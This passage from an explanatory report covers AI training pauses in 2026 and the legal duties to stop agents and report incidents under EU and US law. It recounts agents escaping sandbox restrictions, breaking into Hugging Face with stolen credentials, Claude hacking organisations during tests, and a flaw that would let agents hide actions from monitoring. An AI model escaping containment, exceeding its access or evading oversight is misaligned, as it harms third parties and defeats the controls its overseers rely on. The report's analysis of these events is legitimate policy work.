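Caution also raises developers' costs and slows their work. OpenAI says its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A developer that pauses alone may also fall behind competitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

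Anthropic's decision of 30 November, 11 days after its stock market debut, shows the same tension. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's interpretation is that pressure from investors and competitors led to the shorter period. Amodei has said that the period may become longer.

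### The large stops of 2026

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune reports that smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

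Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August because OpenAI had not moved them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

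The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further security tests. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents on federal websites, and said it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

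OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, which it announced on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which matches the time from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI had announced the wider pause only about six days before resuming training.

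The public largely has to take OpenAI's word that it met its conditions. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

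Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. A week later, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluation runs. The hacks were probably the reason for the halt. It is unclear when the evaluations resumed, but Anthropic has since told outside testers to restrict their network connections.

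The company's November decision also delays the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with progress on safety by then.

All these stops affected developers' own research or tests. They show that a company can halt costly work for days or weeks, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if thousands of customers depended on the agents.

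### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's cyber tests in July show the danger of restarting too early, since agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Before restarting a customer's agent, a provider should know which session caused the problem, whether other sessions did the same, and which transactions remain unfinished. It should then replay the incident against the repaired system and have someone try to get around the repair, as OpenAI did in September. A replay alone is not enough because an agent that can't use its old route may look for a new one.

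The provider can restore the agent in stages, first requiring approval for each action and withholding the credential it misused, then allowing more freedom if there are no further incidents. After pausing a long-running model that staff were using internally, OpenAI restored only limited access at first. Someone who is not responsible for the agent's revenue should approve the restart. If the agent reached an outside organisation's systems, the provider also needs that organisation's account of what happened, because the provider's own trace covers only part of the incident.

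### What the law requires and allows

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. If an invoice agent were high-risk, a safe state would presumably exclude a payment that might go out twice. The article sets no threshold for how probable or serious harm must be before someone stops the system.

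Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26(5), deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations together with the logging duties. Until they apply, a provider's right to stop a customer's agent depends mainly on its contract with that customer.

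National market surveillance authorities can also intervene under Article 79. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, which could leave many hosted agents without their underlying model at once.

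These powers are too slow for an attack in progress. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office may delay intervention, and that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to intervene in what agents do. The powers are better suited to a provider that keeps selling a defective agent after an incident.

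In the United States, several bills before Congress would create shutdown duties or powers. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

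The bill covers few systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a system must have cost over $100 million in computing to train, and that an operator offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing, although the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill began in a test. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

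The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let companies decide whether to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his objection that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software.

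Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects in ITPro that AI runs on so many phones, laptops and networks that someone would have to find every copy before shutting it down. This applies much less to hosted agents, because they run on infrastructure the provider controls. The larger difficulty for hosted agents is that these bills concern whole models or a company's development work. A government order to shut down a model would stop every bookkeeping agent built on it, including those of small providers that had done nothing wrong. An order aimed at one harmful session would usually arrive after the session had ended.

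## Which incidents must be reported to authorities under AI laws?

A provider that has stopped an agent may also have to tell a public authority what happened. The EU and three American states have passed AI laws that include reporting duties. Most of these duties fall on the developer that trained the model, not on the company that runs the agent. The laws define a reportable incident mainly by the harm it caused, so an agent can break into a third party's servers without clearly triggering any of these duties. Laws on data breaches and network security may require a separate notice about the same event.

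### The EU duty on developers of powerful models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. Such models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union, and the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

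The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this phrase into days. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Under its Commitment 9, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the point at which the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
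- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The same deadlines apply if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, the first report is due by 6 March. If the developer sends it on 6 March, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report is due by 9 June.

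Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta did not sign. A developer that has not signed still has to report under Article 55, but must show in another way that its reports are prompt enough.

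The duty has applied since August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also published a template for the reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

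### The EU duty on providers of high-risk systems

Article 73 covers AI systems, not models, so it is the EU duty most likely to reach a provider of hosted agents. The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which lists four outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
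- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or to the environment

The system's malfunction may lead to the outcome directly or indirectly. The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the outcome, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In most cases, it must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If the provider does not yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

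The 15 days in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a customer notices an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March, an authority could expect the report by 16 March, which leaves the provider six days. Article 26(5) requires the customer to inform the provider immediately, but a provider may still want a short, explicit deadline in its contract. The provider must also inform the authority before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to copy the contents of a session's machine before ending the session.

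In its September 2025 draft guidelines on Article 73, the Commission interprets two of the outcomes narrowly (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A disruption of critical infrastructure is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. It is "irreversible" if, for instance, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or essential data such as patient records cannot be restored. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with EU Charter rights on a large scale.

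Under this reading, a hospital's agent could delete a month of appointments without causing a reportable disruption if the hospital had a backup and no patient was in danger. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticized the definition for using vague or undefined terms. The draft makes one part of the definition more predictable, but it does so by excluding many events that an authority could learn from.

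Article 73 applies to almost nothing for now, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules together with the logging duties. A provider whose agent screens job applicants will therefore probably have no duty to report under Article 73 until the end of 2027. Once the duty applies, failure to report could cost the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

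Some of these reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office oversees AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as the law firm analysis on Mondaq explains. It also oversees AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI built a high-risk agent on its own model, it would therefore report incidents to the AI Office, whereas a small company that built the same agent on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority.

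### The three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

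- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions

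Deception is reportable only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, so a company that found an agent on its servers would not have to wait for the developer to do so.

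California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

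*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) observes that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The main difference between them is therefore how quickly a developer must report one. After identifying an incident, a developer has 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California.

No general federal law in the United States requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A developer that discovers such behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it, according to a Reuters explainer of 16 September, published by CNA. Federal duties arise in other circumstances, such as a loss that matters to investors or the exposure of medical data.

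The table sets out the main terms. Illinois has the same definition and deadline as New York.

| Law | Who must report | Reportable event | First deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
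| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
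| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. In California, fines would reach a similar sum only after several hundred separate violations. The American penalties are small compared with the cost of a training run, so a large developer that fails to report has more reason to worry about its reputation than about the fine.

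### Did California require a report on Hugging Face?

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In an article first published on Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition that the three states share. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm to people or enormous damage, and the breach caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in losses. Whether OpenAI had to report it therefore depends on the fourth kind, deception, and each part of that definition is open to argument.

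The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, since they reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. It is less clear whether they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to finish their tasks with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But the agents might have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide it.

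OpenAI's later account does not settle the point. The agents coordinated through notes in a package service that OpenAI ran, and responders could read those notes once they looked. This suggests that the channel was uncontrolled more than concealed. Some agents also used other people's credentials, which may have misled Hugging Face, but the statute covers only deception of the developer.

Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that any deception took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure whether models could exploit software flaws in a controlled environment, and as far as they know, it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to break into systems and had switched off safeguards for that purpose, so the agents showed the kind of behaviour the test was meant to elicit. This reply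 is weak for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was not one of the test's targets.

Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to meet to be that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They see a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries as far from an event that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. They add that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, so greater cyber skill alone may not meet the requirement.

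There are also arguments that the breach was reportable. SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to particular kinds of model conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The breach involved both. Arnold and Llerena also wrote in July, before OpenAI and its outside investigators had published their reports. The scale and speed of the attack described in those reports make it easier to argue that the breach demonstrated a higher risk, even though the actual damage was small. A cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to report such an event today, but a court could still side with a developer that had not.

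If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and counting from that date, the report would be due on 4 August. But an incident of this kind does not require a victim outside the company. If the relevant event was the agents' evasion of OpenAI's own controls, the alert of 27 June might count as discovery. The report would then have been due on 12 July, the day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's staff did not recognise the June activity as serious, and SB 53 does not specify how much a company must understand before it has "discovered" an incident.

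Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the definition requires a developer to know, before it reports, things that often become clear only after an investigation, such as whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident indicates greater danger. A report is meant to start that investigation. They add that the reports contain little more than the date and a brief summary, so California would have learned less from even a mandatory report on Hugging Face than from what OpenAI published voluntarily.

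The public may not learn whether OpenAI reported the breach to California. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the state legislature an annual report, from 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under SB 53, the Office must anonymise and aggregate the information in that report.

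### Was the breach a serious incident in the EU?

The four outcomes in Article 3(49) fit the Hugging Face breach poorly. Nobody has reported a death or an injury. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, the breach did not threaten anyone's life, and the company replaced credentials and kept operating. Theft of personal data could infringe fundamental rights, since the EU Charter protects personal data, but under the draft guidelines the interference would have to be significant and large-scale. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the Act does not specify whether the cost of that work counts as harm to property or how high it must be.

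The draft guidelines also offer only an analogy here. The law firm Freshfields notes that they explicitly cover only reports on high-risk systems under Article 73, not developers' reports under Article 55. The AI Office could interpret the same words more broadly for powerful models.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is much clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An intrusion that reached administrator level in several clusters very likely counts as one. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to send a first report, counting from the day its responders made the connection.

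OpenAI seems to have informed the Commission sooner than that. A news report carried by Euronext at the end of July quotes a Commission official confirming that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, so it notified the Commission within about a day of the discovery. The official described these contacts as bilateral and expected more information, so the first notice may not have contained everything the Code requires.

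A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident does not make the developer look for incidents. Anthropic discovered in August that Claude had reached an outside system during a test the previous January. If the Code had required a report on that incident, the five-day deadline would have fallen in August, about seven months after the event.

### Models that are still in testing

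All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to tests. Article 2(8) excludes work done before a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how the exclusion applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exclusion probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is more certain. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped.

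The exception for real-world testing does not clearly support the Commission's case. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data. OpenAI's agents ended up acting in the real world, but the company had intended to keep them inside a closed environment, and nobody had planned a trial outside it.

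A Commission official, quoted anonymously by Euronews, answered the objection by saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Euronews adds that the breach affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

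The comparison with a virus explains why the Commission wants the power, but it is not based on the text. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on the stage the model had reached, regardless of where its effects were felt. A court that followed the Commission would have to accept that harm outside the test brings the activity back under the Act, but the article contains no such condition.

Other arguments for applying the Act rely less on the escape. One concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach alongside an unreleased model. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose developer must report serious incidents. If Sol was on the EU market before the test began, the exclusion for pre-release work on a model would not cover it. This is the simplest argument for a reporting duty, although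 OpenAI could point out that Sol played a smaller part than the unreleased model and ran with reduced safeguards.

Apollo Research has argued that the Act can also apply once a company deploys a system internally, because it covers systems put into service for a company's own use as well as those sold to others. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, internal or external. This argument would help the Commission apply the Act to an agent that writes code for its developer's staff every day, but it would help less with the Hugging Face breach, where the agents were taking a test.

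Another argument concerns the developer's precautions rather than the incident itself. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on this basis would not require proof that the breach met the definition of a serious incident. It would still require an explanation of how a duty that mentions development fits with an article that excludes it, at least for a model that no one outside the company could use.

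### What has the Commission done so far?

By early December 2026 the Commission had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and had received replies. It had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company breached the Act. The requests are legally a preliminary step, though some press reports call them an investigation.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. In serious cases, the Commission can then restrict the model's availability in the EU.

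The Commission sent the first requests in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes them as the first use of the Commission's new powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, security requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and copyright requests to about twenty. The security requests covered containment of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release.

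On the same day, the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Euronews wrote that the experts were concerned many incidents might go unreported.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on Monday 9 November, dates these questions to the previous Friday, while Bloomberg dates the requests to October.

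Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that the two companies had reported their incidents, but that the reports had not given the Commission an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. More detailed forms will not help with incidents that the developer has not noticed.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Both companies seem to have told the Commission about their main incidents before the public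 knew, so any proceedings may concern their safety precautions more than late reporting.

### Agents built on another company's model

A company that hosts agents on a rented model currently has almost no duty to report incidents under these laws. Suppose a 40-person firm runs the bookkeeping agent on a large developer's model, and the agent breaks into a supplier's file store while looking for a delivery note. The firm did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, however much revenue it earns. Article 55 does not cover it either. Article 73 would not apply even after 2027 if the agent only matched and paid invoices, because that use is not high-risk.

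The firm's position could change in two ways. If it modified the model heavily, it could become the model's provider under EU law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a company would normally use to adapt a model to invoices. The firm is more likely to change the agent's purpose. If it also let the agent decide on credit for sole traders, it would probably have to report serious incidents from December 2027. Even then, the break-in at the supplier might not count as a serious incident, because Article 3(49) does not list unauthorised access as such.

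The model's developer may also have to report the break-in. California's duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of a developer's frontier models, no matter who ran the agent. The Code of Practice also bases reporting on the model's involvement. If the intrusion was serious enough, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

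The developer may never learn of an incident, because only the firm holds the full trace. These laws place the reporting duty on the developer but do not require the firm to share its information.

The laws offer providers some voluntary channels for passing information on. Under the Code, developers should tell companies that build on their models how to report serious incidents, and in California anyone can notify the Office of Emergency Services. Article 89 of the AI Act lets a company that builds on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office if it believes the model's developer has infringed the Act. A provider may hesitate to use these channels if the report would reveal its own weak controls.

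Attacks by customers fit the American definition even less well than accidents do. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 compromised several organisations, but it caused no known deaths or injuries. Human operators tricked the model by posing as security testers, and the model did not deceive Anthropic. The same campaign today would therefore probably not be a critical safety incident in California.

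Under the Code, the campaign would clearly count as a serious cyberattack involving a model. The first report would have been due after five days, halfway through Anthropic's ten-day response. Anthropic could have sent a short notice then and the details later. If a provider running such agents on another company's model had made the same discovery, the AI laws of 2026 would not have required it to notify any authority.

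## When must a provider tell its customers and others its agents have affected?

A provider with no duty to report under the AI laws may still have to give notice under general laws on personal data, network security and software products. These laws apply whether or not AI was involved, and several can apply to one event. Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act among the EU laws that bind agent providers at the same time. Each law requires notice to a particular group, such as regulators, users or the people whose data leaked. None of them gives a company a general right to be told when another firm's agent has entered its systems.

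### Personal data and the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the bookkeeping example, the customer is normally the controller of the personal data in its invoices, and the provider is its processor.

A personal data breach is a security breach that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. Under *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must then tell the data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that takes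 longer must explain why. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. It must document every breach, including those it does not have to report.

The 72 hours start when the controller is sufficiently certain that the breach affects personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* stresses that 72 hours is an outer limit, so a controller that can notify on the first day must do so. The processor has no fixed deadline in hours. European data protection authorities generally treat the controller as aware once its processor has informed it, so a slow provider delays the customer's deadline. If a provider took four days to tell its customer, the authority might not hear of the breach until the seventh day.

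In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high.

### Network security and NIS2

The NIS2 Directive sets security and reporting duties for companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing and managed services, in which one company runs another's IT systems. According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 also applies to software sold as a service and covers cloud providers that are at least medium-sized. A hosted agent sold by subscription probably counts as such a service. The 40-person bookkeeping firm would usually be too small, because a medium-sized company generally has at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets.

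Under NIS2, companies must, where appropriate, tell the recipients of their service about significant incidents likely to disrupt it. They must also report significant incidents to the national cyber security authority or incident response team. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises the timetable for these reports: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within one month. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on each country's own law.

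Providers need to report only "significant" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines the term for several types of digital company and sets the same thresholds for cloud and managed service providers. An incident is significant if it meets any of the criteria below.

| Event | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Direct financial loss to the provider, actual or possible | More than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower |
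| Complete outage of the service | More than 30 minutes |
| Limited availability | More than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour |
| Compromised data, with malice suspected | No minimum number of users |
| Compromised data, without suspected malice | More than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Unauthorised access, with malice suspected | Capable of causing severe operational disruption |
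| Theft of the provider's trade secrets, actual or possible | No minimum |
| Death or considerable damage to someone's health, actual or possible | One person |

The financial threshold counts only the provider's own losses. These include overtime, forensic work, legal advice and compensation to customers, but not fines or later security upgrades. A provider must add up losses from incidents with the same apparent root cause if at least two occur within six months. Two such incidents that cost €300,000 each would be significant together, though neither would be alone.

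When data is compromised, whether the provider must report it depends largely on whether the provider suspects malice. Suppose a provider has 33,000 customers with one user each, all in the EU, and its agent sends one customer's price list to another. If a software fault was the cause, the provider would not have to report until the fault had affected more than 1,650 users. If someone had planted an instruction in an invoice to make the agent do this, the provider would have to report even if only one customer was affected.

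If a provider halts every agent for more than 30 minutes because it fears a break-in, the halt may itself count as a significant incident under the outage threshold. The regulation exempts scheduled interruptions and planned maintenance, but an emergency stop is neither. Duty staff should therefore know that the stop may start a 24-hour deadline for an early warning. That is a poor reason to leave a dangerous agent running, since sending the warning takes far less work than dealing with a break-in.

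NIS2 also combines the duty to notify with a duty to monitor. Under the regulation, companies should monitor their networks for incidents and near misses, including by watching for unusual outbound traffic. If a customer, a journalist or anyone else alerts a company to a possible incident, it must assess the report in a timely manner. The company counts as "aware" once it is reasonably certain, after this first assessment, that a significant incident has occurred.

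### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover hosted agents?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and also cover products already on the market. Most of its other rules will apply from 11 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* reporting page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. A single online platform sends the reports to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

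Most hosted agents fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises Commission guidance of 27 July, explains that the Act covers software only if it is supplied to the user to run, for example as a download. Software that runs remotely is usually out of scope. An invoice agent that employees use only through a web browser would therefore not be covered.

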